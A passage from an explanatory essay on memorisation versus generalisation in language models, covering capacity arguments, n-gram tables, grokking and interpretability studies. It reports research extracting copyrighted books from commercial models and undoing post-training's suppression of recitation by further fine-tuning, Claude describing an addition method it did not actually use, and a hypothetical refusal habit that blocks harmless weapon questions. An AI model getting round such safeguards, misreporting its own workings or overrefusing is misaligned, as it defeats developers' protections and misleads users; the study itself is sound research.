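Limited memory does not always lead a model to find a pattern that would save space. Basareh and colleagues also tested facts with some structure, such as the relation "sibling", where each fact implies its mirror image. With careful tuning, the network could learn these with a smaller width than it needed for the same number of random facts. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, it needed the same width for both.

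Goedecke reports a suggestion from the writer Gwern that a model with an endless supply of text can keep improving by memorising new things and making simple connections, so it may never need to learn deeper patterns. An enormous model trained repeatedly on a small dataset might be pushed towards those deeper patterns. Goedecke says the big companies have probably not tried this. Gwern's suggestion does not conflict with the argument from memory limits, which shows only that a model has learned some general patterns, and simple connections are general patterns too.

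Even models with far too little room to store their training data memorise some of it. Morris and colleagues trained a network with 20 million parameters on more English text than it could hold, and found that it had mostly memorised the passages with the rarest words. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised passages contained stray text in other languages. Given a single token, the network could reproduce one Japanese passage in full. It had presumably learned a lot about English that helped it predict the English passages, but nothing that helped with Japanese, so memorising the passage was the only way to lower the loss on it.

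### What a flat loss curve shows

The third premise is that the loss fell far below a naive baseline and then levelled off. The levelling off adds almost nothing to the argument, though people who make the argument often emphasise it. If a model can learn only how common each token is, its loss levels off at a poor value because it has nothing more to learn. The loss of a model that has memorised a small dataset also levels off, near zero. A flat curve means that more training of the same kind would not help much, and the argument is no weaker if engineers stop a run while the loss is still falling slowly.

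Willison (2024) quotes Betker's remark about models converging, but Betker uses the word to mean that different models end up alike. That similarity would not prove that they had learned general patterns either, because two lookup tables made from the same text would agree perfectly.

The level of the loss matters much more, but a network can reach a low training loss through memorisation alone, as the networks that learned random strings did. The argument therefore depends mostly on the loss on held-out text.

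For much of the history of large language models, though, the training loss and the held-out loss have been almost the same, because the training program records the penalty on each passage before it adjusts the parameters. If each passage comes up only once and has no copies elsewhere in the data, the training loss, like the held-out loss, measures how well the model predicts text it has not yet learned from.

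In 2019, researchers commonly made tens or hundreds of passes, called epochs, over their training data. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) proposed making a single pass over a larger dataset instead. It reported that with one epoch the model does not overfit, meaning that it does not get better on its training text at the expense of new text. By 2024, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* described a single pass as standard for recent language models. Finzi and colleagues describe the gap between training loss and loss on new text as extremely small when there are few epochs.

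Morris and colleagues found a related effect when they tried to tell which passages a model had trained on. They guessed that a passage was in the training data if the model's loss on it was below a certain cutoff. This test works well when a model has trained on little text, but less well as the amount of text grows. They used small models to derive a formula for how well the test would do, and its predictions were mostly within a few percentage points when they checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts that the test does no better than chance on a model with 100 or more training tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter model had nearly 1,900. If the formula holds at that size, the model's loss on an average passage is about the same whether or not the passage was in its training data.

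When a model trains on the same text more than once, its training loss is no longer a reliable guide to its loss on held-out text. *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023), a post from the research group fast.ai, describes training an existing language model on a set of exam questions three times over. The training loss dropped so suddenly and sharply at the end of each pass that the researchers looked for a bug. From the second pass on, the program was measuring the loss on questions the model had already learned from. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) rejects training loss as a measure for the same reason. In its experiments, models trained on less text, repeated more often, had a lower training loss but a higher loss on held-out text.

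Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, write that developers increasingly repeat text in pretraining because the supply of public human writing is growing more slowly than demand. They measured the value of repetition by the loss on held-out text. A token in a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one, so one repetition does little harm. Later passes were worth less, especially for models with few tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the runs that allowed the comparison, a model trained on several passes over its text did worse on new text than a model of the same size trained on a single pass.

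If a developer repeats text during training, the training loss is no longer good evidence of generalisation, which has to be measured on a separate held-out set. However, repetition hardly changes the comparison between the model's capacity and the size of its training data. If the 15 trillion tokens were really 3.75 trillion used four times each, a model that stores 3.6 bits per parameter would have about 0.008 bits of capacity for each distinct token, which is still very little.

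### Is the limit on capacity needed at all?

If the argument from memory limits relies so heavily on held-out text, we can make a shorter argument without the limits. The model predicts text it has never seen far better than a naive baseline does. A table of stored examples doesn't help with such text, so the model must have learned regularities that examples share. This argument doesn't depend on capacity, so it would apply equally to a model a thousand times larger than its training text. However, both arguments assume that the table holds whole examples. A table of short word sequences, or n-gram table, does help with new text, and this objection applies to both arguments.

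The shorter argument is better when we can be sure that the test text is new, but often we can't. People copy text between web pages, and published tests can end up in the training data, as probably happened with GPT-4. Outsiders without the training data cannot check. The limit on capacity is useful because it applies to the training text itself, so we don't need to find a passage that is certain to be new. Someone who knows only that a model has 8 billion parameters and a low loss over trillions of distinct training tokens can conclude that it learned general patterns.

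There is a mathematical version of this reasoning, which links the two arguments. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, proved that a model must do well on new tokens if it fits its training data and is small in comparison with it. Apart from a very small term, their guarantee is

loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + Δ √((S ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

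Here S is the size of the compressed model in bits, *m* is the number of training tokens, Δ is the range of values that the loss on a token can take, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The important quantity is S/*m*, the size of the model per token of training text. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter has an S of 32 billion. With 15 trillion tokens and a Δ of 20 bits, the last term is about half a bit. If the compressed model had a training loss of 3 bits, its loss on new tokens would almost certainly be at most about 3.5 bits, compared with 17 bits for guessing at random.

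Lotfi and colleagues derived guarantees that real models of up to 70 billion parameters do better than guessing. The guarantees are looser when there is less text per parameter. Finzi and colleagues derived tighter ones, but in their example, with 20 tokens per parameter, the loss on new tokens could still be up to 2.6 bits above the training loss. The measured gap is far smaller.

The theorem's guarantee is also limited to passages that were in the training text. The "new tokens" it covers are new continuations of those passages, as if someone had gone back to the middle of a document and let its author write the next word again. Many sentences can continue in several ways, so a model could not meet the guarantee just by repeating what came next the first time. But people mostly give language models new prompts, and to find out how well a model handles those, we still have to test it on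 text it has not seen.

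## What the argument from memory limits leaves open

The argument from memory limits rules out a table of whole training passages, but not a table of short fragments, which can predict sentences that nobody has written before.

### A table of fragments

An n-gram table gives the probability of the next word by counting:

P(word | context) = (times the context comes before that word) / (times the context occurs)

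In *How a model got its weights*, Trott gives the example of "that iguana". If the context is one word long, the probability of "iguana" after "that" is the number of times "that iguana" appears in the training text, divided by the number of times "that" appears.

Consider a toy language in which every sentence looks like "the cat sees a dog". Each noun has "the" or "a" in front of it, there are 100 nouns and 100 verbs to choose from, and every sentence ends with a full stop. This allows 4 million different sentences. Suppose the training text consists of a million sentences picked at random, so that most of the possible ones never occur in it. A table of word pairs would then have entries like these:

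| Word | Next word | Approximate count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | the | 500,000 | 1/2 |
| the | cat | 10,000 | 1/100 |
| cat | sees | 100 | 1/200 |
| sees | a | 5,000 | 1/2 |
| a | dog | 10,000 | 1/100 |
| dog | full stop | 10,000 | 1/2 |

Even if "the cat sees a dog" is missing from the training text, the table predicts it fairly well. Encoding its six tokens with the table's probabilities takes 1 + 6.64 + 7.64 + 1 + 6.64 + 1 = 23.92 bits, or about 4 bits per token. Treating all 203 tokens of the language as equally likely would take 7.7 bits per token.

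This table meets every premise of the argument. The training text has 6 million tokens, which take up 46 million bits at 7.7 bits each. The table has about 10,500 entries, each with 20 bits for the count and 16 bits to identify its word pair, so it takes up about 380,000 bits, less than a hundredth of the size of the text. The loss falls to about 4 bits and stays there, because more text hardly changes the probabilities. Yet the table records only which words have stood next to each other and how often.

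The table would also miss a very simple rule. Even if the second article in a sentence always differed from the first, the table would give "the" and "a" a probability of one half each after the verb, because its contexts are only one word long.

We therefore cannot use the argument to distinguish a model that has learned grammar from one that has counted word pairs, because both have learned something that many examples share. To show that a large language model is more than an n-gram table, we need evidence about how well such tables predict real text and how much space they take up.

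Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, supplied both. They counted token sequences in 360 billion tokens of text and used the counts to predict the tokens in documents they had held out. A prediction counted as correct if the true next token got more than half of the probability. With contexts of up to four tokens, 29% of predictions were correct. They then removed the limit and used the longest run of preceding tokens that appeared anywhere in the training text, which raised the figure to 47%. The longer contexts worked well for completing long words like "hippopotamus", common phrases and names, but poorly for recalling facts.

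The tables that reach these figures are enormous. For 1.4 trillion tokens of text, a table of five-token sequences would take up 28 terabytes, ten times as much as the text itself at two bytes per token. The unlimited version avoids building a table by keeping the whole text with an index, and together they take up 3.5 times as much space as the text alone. Both versions are larger than the text, so neither meets the premise that the data exceed the model. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the space that the five-token table needs. A developer could shrink the table by dropping rare sequences, but would lose the predictions that depend on them. The limit on memory therefore does rule out complete tables of the longer fragments needed to predict real text.

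Tables of short fragments do fit in memory, but they lack information that language models use. Suppose a user asks for an answer in French and then pastes in a 300-word question in English. A five-token table predicts each token from only the previous four, so it would lose the request for French and continue in English. A table with unlimited contexts would help only if the same 300 words had occurred before. Tables also fail on new words. No entry contains the made-up name Crevyzik, so after it the table can only fall back on how common each word is in general. Trott explains that neural networks avoid this problem by representing words as vectors, which lets them treat a new sequence like similar ones in their training data.

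The objection still has some force. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that Nguyen (2024) could find a rule based on n-gram counts that picked the same most likely token as a language model for 68–79% of the model's predictions. This test is generous because it uses whichever rule works best for each token, and the model may have reached the same answer in a different way. But the result suggests that much of what a model predicts on ordinary text is not very sophisticated.

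N-gram tables also describe small models quite well early in training. Trott reports on a 2024 study by Tyler Chang and others, who compared models of about 124 million parameters with n-gram tables throughout training. After about 1,000 steps, the models' predictions most resembled the frequencies of single tokens. They then came closest to tables of two, three, four and five tokens, in that order, and after that no such table captured them well. Other researchers have found the same sequence in models of other sizes.

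A large model does not simply contain the table either. Liu, Min and colleagues found that their unlimited counts correctly predicted more than 20% of the tokens that Llama 2 had predicted very badly. Mixing the two sets of predictions gave better results than the neural model alone, even when that model had 70 billion parameters, and it would not have helped if the model had already absorbed the counts.

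### Whole books in the parameters

A model with limited total capacity can still store whole books, because a novel takes up only a tiny part of that capacity. Researchers have known for years that models store some texts word for word, and roughly which ones. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) recounts how Carlini, Kandpal and their colleagues had shown by 2022 that models reproduce a passage far more often if the training data contains many copies of it. They also found that memorisation increased with model size and with the amount of preceding text in the prompt. These findings gave developers a reason to remove duplicates from their training data.

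Repetition still matters, though more in some models than in others. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested models whose training data is public. Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, reproduced passages in 0.9% of attempts when they occurred once in its training data and in 48.5% when they occurred at least ten times, though the second figure is based on only 26 passages. For Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters, the figures were 0.2% and 2.8%.

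Size has a similar effect. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes networks trained to memorise random sequences of zeros and ones. Larger networks needed to see a sequence fewer times, and the largest could memorise one after seeing it once. Networks that had already memorised many random sequences also learned new ones faster. In real language models, according to *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), the share of tested training text that a model can reproduce rises steadily each time its size is multiplied. The share varies widely between model families and reaches nearly 10% in StarCoder, which was trained on program code. Newer models do not necessarily memorise more, since Olmo 3 had a lower rate than Olmo 2 at the same sizes.

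Averages like these hide the most striking cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They counted a passage of 50 tokens as memorised if the model gave its exact wording a probability of at least one in a thousand. This threshold is strict, because a model must give each token a probability of about 87% on average to reach it. In books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and famous quotations met it.

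Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. For most of the 200 books, memorised passages covered less than 2% of the text. *Sandman Slim*, whose author had sued Llama's maker, Meta, stayed below 0.4% in every model. Capacity alone cannot explain such differences. With a stricter threshold of one in a hundred, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 91% of the Harry Potter book, while an earlier Llama with 65 billion parameters had memorised only 25%.

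Commercial models store books too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so these figures do not show which models have memorised more. Most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and an attempt on a novel published after the models' training failed completely, as expected.

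Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report even higher coverage after further training. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single stretches of more than 460 words. The coverage measure counts matches as short as five words. When the researchers trained models on one author's books and tested them on other authors', about three quarters of the matching text lay in runs of fewer than ten words. Some cases are still beyond doubt, such as GPT-4o's reproduction of 69% of the children's novel *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words. Although different companies made the three models, they tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books, which suggests that the data largely determined what they stored.

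This is consistent with the arithmetic behind the argument. If the books in Books3 average 100,000 tokens, storing 0.6% of that collection would use only about 0.14% of the capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model. But because a model can store some text, nobody can use the argument to show that a particular paragraph is not a copy, and someone has to search the training data to establish that.

Researchers who have done so find that long copies are rare in reply to ordinary sentences. In the tests by Barmina and colleagues, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of training text of 50 tokens or more. Without any prompt, the models usually reproduced about as much training text as when the researchers deliberately tried to extract it. Most of it was duplicated licences, program code and templates. Such text complicates the argument, because storing a licence once lowers the loss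 on every page that contains it. The licence therefore counts as something that many examples share, although most people would say the model had memorised it.

### When memorising helps

In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a learner may need to use some of its capacity for memorisation to do well on new cases. His argument starts from the fact that many kinds of data have a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare.

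Suppose a tenth of all cases belong to 10,000 rare kinds, so that each kind makes up one case in 100,000. In a training set of 100,000 examples, about 37% of these kinds will turn up exactly once, and those kinds will account for about 3.7% of future cases. If the right answer for each kind has to come from an example of that kind, a learner that ignores one-off examples will have to guess in those cases, whereas storing them would let it recognise the next case of the same kind. The learner cannot tell which one-off examples come from rare kinds and which are mistakes in the data, so it may do best to store both.

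The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* uses penguins as an example. If a model's general pattern for birds were changed to fit penguins, the pattern might become worse for birds overall. Storing the penguin as an exception protects the general pattern.

Morris and colleagues' finding that their network mostly memorised the passages with the rarest words fits this account. So does much of what people want from a language model, such as the name of a small town's mayor, which no general pattern would supply. Feldman's argument shows that we should not treat memorisation and generalisation as opposites, as if every bit used for one were lost to the other. It does not show that any particular stored passage is useful, and it is hard to see how reciting *1984* word for word would help a model with other text.

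### Room to memorise is not a reason to memorise

An experiment published in 2017 casts doubt on an explanation that often accompanies the argument from memory limits, that the model learned general patterns because it had no room to do anything else. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on ImageNet's photographs with random ones, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "teapot". Image-recognition networks learned the random labels anyway. As there was no pattern to find, they must have memorised the labels, so they had enough capacity to do so. Yet networks of the same design, trained on the correct labels, recognise new photographs well.

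Older theories of learning guaranteed good results on new examples only for models that could not memorise their training data. They set no limit on how badly other models might do, so they gave no reason to expect networks that can memorise their data to generalise. If such networks generalise anyway, limited capacity may not be why language models generalise either.

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes a more likely reason, which is that networks learn shared patterns faster than random labels. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that helps with the current examples. Examples that share a pattern move the parameters in the same direction again and again, while a random label has an effect only when its own example comes up. Networks may also favour simple patterns from the start, because a random choice of parameters is much more likely to produce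 a simple function than a complicated one.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, observed this order directly. They made up a language with 60 words in six classes of ten. Each sentence has one word from each of five classes in a fixed order, and a word from the sixth class at the beginning or the end. This allows them to calculate how well a network can do without memorising anything:

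- A network that knows nothing needs 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.4 bits, for a sentence.
- A network that knows the grammar, but not which sentences were in its training data, needs log₂ (2 × 10⁶), or 20.9 bits.
- A network that needs fewer than 20.9 bits for its training sentences must have memorised something about them.

They trained networks of three sizes for a million steps. In all three, the loss on training sentences and on held-out sentences at first fell together towards 20.9 bits. The smallest network stayed there. The two larger ones went on to memorise their training sentences, so their loss on those sentences fell below 20.9 bits while their loss on held-out sentences rose again.

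Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the account by Morris and colleagues, in which models memorise until they run out of capacity and only then start to generalise. But the grammar in Wang and colleagues' experiment is very simple, and a network can learn it within a few hundred training steps. Whether a model memorises or generalises first may depend on how hard the pattern is to find compared with how hard the examples are to store.

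The opposite order, in which a network gets nearly all its training examples right long before it does well on held-out ones, is called grokking. Power and colleagues described it in 2022, in small networks learning tasks such as modular division. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 times 2 is 10, which wraps around to 3. A network can learn such answers one by one or find a procedure that works for all of them.

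Song and Ye wanted to predict how large a network has to be before it groks. They could not do this from capacity alone, because some of their networks generalised at once despite having room to memorise. In arithmetic on a clock with 107 hours, for instance, about 49,000 parameters should be enough to store all the training answers, but even with about 137,000 parameters, at least one of ten runs learned the held-out problems with no delay.

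Song and Ye therefore compared how fast a network generalises with how fast it memorises. The generalisation time is the number of passes over the training problems a network needs to get 99% of the held-out problems right. To measure the memorisation time, they trained a network of the same size on random questions with random answers, which contained as much information as the real training answers, and counted the passes until it got 99% of them right. They repeated both measurements for a range of network sizes, with ten random starting points each, on clocks with ten different prime numbers of hours from 97 to 139.

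The memorisation time depended on the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill, *f*. The measurements roughly followed

memorisation time ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 *f*)

A network needs about 37 passes through the data to memorise them if they fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. Larger networks therefore memorise the same data much faster. They also generalise faster, but generalisation time falls less steeply as networks grow. Small networks finish generalising before they finish memorising. Beyond a certain size, networks finish memorising first and generalise after a delay, which is called grokking.

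The size at which the two times were equal was a good guide to where grokking began. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes came in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988, where 1 would be perfect. But the predictions were consistently too high, and grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. When Song and Ye extended their formulas to larger primes, the formulas implied that no network would grok reliably on a clock with more than about 168 hours. The limit in their experiments appeared to be somewhat higher. Some sizes grokked in all ten runs at 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes they tried did at 193, 197 or 199.

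These were tiny networks that went over the same few thousand problems many times, whereas a large language model sees most of its text only once or a few times. But something similar seems to hold for image generators. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that the networks used in practice have room to memorise their training pictures. The number of training steps before they start memorising grows in proportion to the number of pictures, and with a large collection, engineers stop long before that point. Larger networks also start memorising sooner. Pham found that smaller image generators began producing new pictures with fewer training examples, and this may be because they were slower to memorise, not just because they had less room.

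All this undermines the claim that limited memory causes a language model to generalise, but the limit is still evidence that the model did generalise. If a student can answer 10,000 different questions with a notebook that holds 100 answers, the student must have learned some methods, even if the student likes methods and would have learned them with a bigger notebook too.

### Conduct learned in post-training

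The argument is strong for pretraining because the text is so much larger than the model. It is weaker for post-training, which uses less than a hundredth as much text for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model has a capacity of 0.004 bits for each pretraining token and 0.56 bits for each post-training token. A model with 405 billion parameters and the same post-training data would have 32 bits per post-training token, nearly twice the roughly 17 bits needed to store a token outright. Pretraining has presumably used up much of this capacity, but later training can overwrite what pretraining stored.

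Any single habit rests on much less data. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests with 10,000 examples of 200 tokens each. At 2.9 bits per token, they contain 5.8 million bits, which is a five-thousandth of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. The model could fit these examples in several ways:

- It could store each request with its refusal.
- It could learn to refuse requests that would help someone cause harm.
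- It could learn to refuse whenever a prompt mentions a weapon, which would also stop it from answering a question about medieval longbows.

The developer cannot tell these apart by calculating the model's capacity, because it has ample room for all of them. The developer has to try new prompts, including harmless ones about weapons and harmful ones that do not mention weapons.

The argument from memory limits compares the size of a fixed body of training text with the model's capacity, so it does not apply to post-training that has no such text. For example, when developers reward a model for solving a mathematics problem, the model writes the solution and the developers only judge whether it is correct.

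In the experiments with books, post-training largely stopped a model from reciting them but did not remove them from its parameters. Meta released two versions of Llama 3.1 405B, one from before it was post-trained as an assistant and one from after. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the earlier version readily reproduced books, while the assistant hardly did. When they trained the assistant further on the novels of Haruki Murakami, it again reproduced most of what the earlier version had, including books by other authors. Training on machine-written stories had much less effect on the models they tried it with. Nobody could have predicted from the size of the model or of its training data that this effect of post-training would be so easy to undo.

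### What the argument does establish

The argument supports the conclusion that most of a model's improvement over blind guessing on its pretraining text comes from patterns that many passages share. It assumes that this text is mostly distinct, that it far exceeds the model's capacity, and that the model's loss on it is far below that of blind guessing. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, shared patterns must account for more than 99% of the improvement, even if every bit of every parameter held training text.

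A shared pattern in this sense may be how often the word "the" appears, the text of a licence that appears on thousands of web pages, or a method for adding numbers. To find out which of these patterns a model has learned, researchers have to test it on carefully chosen new inputs or examine its parameters.

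## What has been found inside trained models

To find out which patterns a model has learned, researchers usually look for structure in its parameters or activations, then alter it to see whether the output changes as expected. The alteration matters because a part can carry information without affecting the output, like the transistors that tracked a pixel's brightness in the chip Jonas and Kording studied.

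### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost completely how a very small network adds. The network was a one-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use, and it was trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers used 30% of them for training. The network grokked, and needed about 10,000 passes through the training sums before it could do nearly all the others.

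The researchers noticed that activations throughout the network rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase, which suggested that the network treats numbers as angles. It turns each number *n* into *nk*/113 of a full turn, for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which is 126, or 13 on this clock. With *k* = 14, each step of 1 turns the hand about 44.6°. After 55 steps the hand has gone round six times and stands at 293.1°, and after 71 steps it stands at 286.7°. The two angles add up to 579.8°, which is the same position as 219.8°, where the hand stands after 13 steps. Full turns don't change the hand's position, so the network needs no separate operation to wrap around at 113.

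The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

For 55 and 71 this gives 0.392 × 0.288 − (−0.920) × (−0.958), or about −0.768, which is the cosine of 219.8°. A similar formula gives the sine.

Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between its own position and the position of the sum. The right answer scores 1, but with a single *k* some wrong answers come very close. If *k* is 14, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so 21 lands almost on top of 13. The other values of *k* separate them:

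| *k* | Score of 13 | Score of 21 | Score of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | −1.97 |

(The real network gives some of the five more weight than others.)

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 units in the network's main layer with values from a formula based on it. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five waves from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. This comes close to meeting Soares's standard of writing by hand a program that does some of what a model learned to do.

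The case also contradicts Guest and colleagues' claim that networks "exclusively house data", because the network calculated the answers to the 70% of sums that were not in its training data.

Because the researchers knew what to look for, they could also watch the procedure develop. It formed between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while performance on the held-out sums hardly changed, so testing the network's answers alone would not have revealed it.

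*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the change as a transition from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". That description is fair as long as the principle is taken to be narrow, because the network can answer only 12,769 questions and would not work for a clock with 114 hours.

No one could have deduced the procedure from the task, either. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses a similar network and reports that the random starting parameters determine which *k* each unit ends up with. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums.

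Nanda and colleagues warn that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. (A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform a task.)

### A bag of heuristics

Ordinary language models seem to do arithmetic less elegantly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four of them, including two versions of Llama 3, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 1,000, so it must produce the answer in one forward pass.

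To find the parts involved, the researchers ran the model on this problem and on another, such as "21 + 17 =". They then copied the activations of one part from the second run into the first and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They repeated this for each part and found that a few attention operations copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late layers produce the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it gets right. In those later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough.

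Most of these units follow a simple rule. One is strongly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for instance, the first number is even. Together, such units can produce an answer that no single unit needs to compute. If one unit raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 165, and a third raises those ending in 8, only 158 gets support from all three.

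Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to rules of this sort. When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still got many of the affected problems right, partly because other rules supported the right answer. When they instead switched off units for several of the rules that applied to a particular problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia, one of the other models, switching off 25 units per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

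They also tried to explain the model's mistakes. Slightly more units were relevant to the problems it got wrong than to the ones it got right, contrary to their first suspicion that too few rules applied to the problems it got wrong. The rules gave the correct answer a little less total support on those problems, but the difference was small, so it only partly explains the mistakes.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation. In Marr's terms this is still an algorithm, but it doesn't work for every pair of numbers. The argument from memory limits did not rule this out, since each heuristic is a pattern shared by thousands of problems, though none is a method for subtraction.

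The researchers acknowledge that they looked for rules that people can recognise, a habit Robin Hill warned about. The interventions show that the rules matter, but not that they best describe what the units do. Models that split numbers into single digits might also work differently, because the methods people use depend on separate digits. The study provides little evidence about models that solve olympiad problems by writing out long chains of working.

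### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. Single units in language models often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the model. The substitute has 30 million components called features, which are easier to interpret because each is active on relatively few inputs. The researchers traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then checked the results by suppressing or replacing some of those features in the real model.

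Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other handles only the last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The last-digit path relies on a memorised addition table for single digits. A procedure that works for a great many sums can therefore contain a small lookup table, so it is not always useful to ask whether a whole model looks up its answers or computes them.

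The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in unexpected places, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, and volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The model uses some of the same parameters for sums and for bibliographies, as we would expect from the argument from memory limits.

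When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the trace for the conversation showed the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, but learned to add by a different process. Anthropic points out in a summary of the research that talking to a model is therefore a limited way to study it, and that people do not know all the details of how their own brains work either. This wrong answer is a reason to check what models say about themselves, though it does not prove that they are always wrong.

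Some of the other traces are harder to explain as recall. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude activated features for Texas, and these led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had only stored a sentence about Dallas and Austin, this swap should not have produced Sacramento. The researchers also found a shortcut that led to Austin without going through Texas, so the model was using both methods at once.

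Gyges could not say what inside Claude had produced a poem about bees. Lindsey and colleagues partly answered a similar question about a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted a planned word of their own into Claude's activations, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

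### A board the network never saw

A network may also need to keep track of a situation. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. To know which moves are legal, you have to know the position and colour of every disc. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and others trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy.

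Li and others used probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations. They then edited the activations to match a different board. In at least some situations, the network's predictions changed to fit the new board, which suggests that the network uses this information.

Simple probes did not work well in that study, and a complicated probe might compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and others, 2023) showed why the simple probes did poorly. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a simple probe trained to detect black is unreliable. Simple probes trained to detect "mine" and "yours" worked, and the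 researchers could change the network's moves by adding and subtracting vectors.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They matched internal features of all seven models to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and the features were very similar across models.

In Othello, a network can represent the board accurately and still use crude methods to choose its moves. Nikankin and colleagues cite a study which found that a network trained on the game picks out legal moves with many separate heuristics.

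### A bad map or a lost driver?

A network can predict well without having an accurate internal model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and others trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. The best network chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes contained streets with physically impossible orientations. Performance also dropped sharply when they repeatedly forced detours. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

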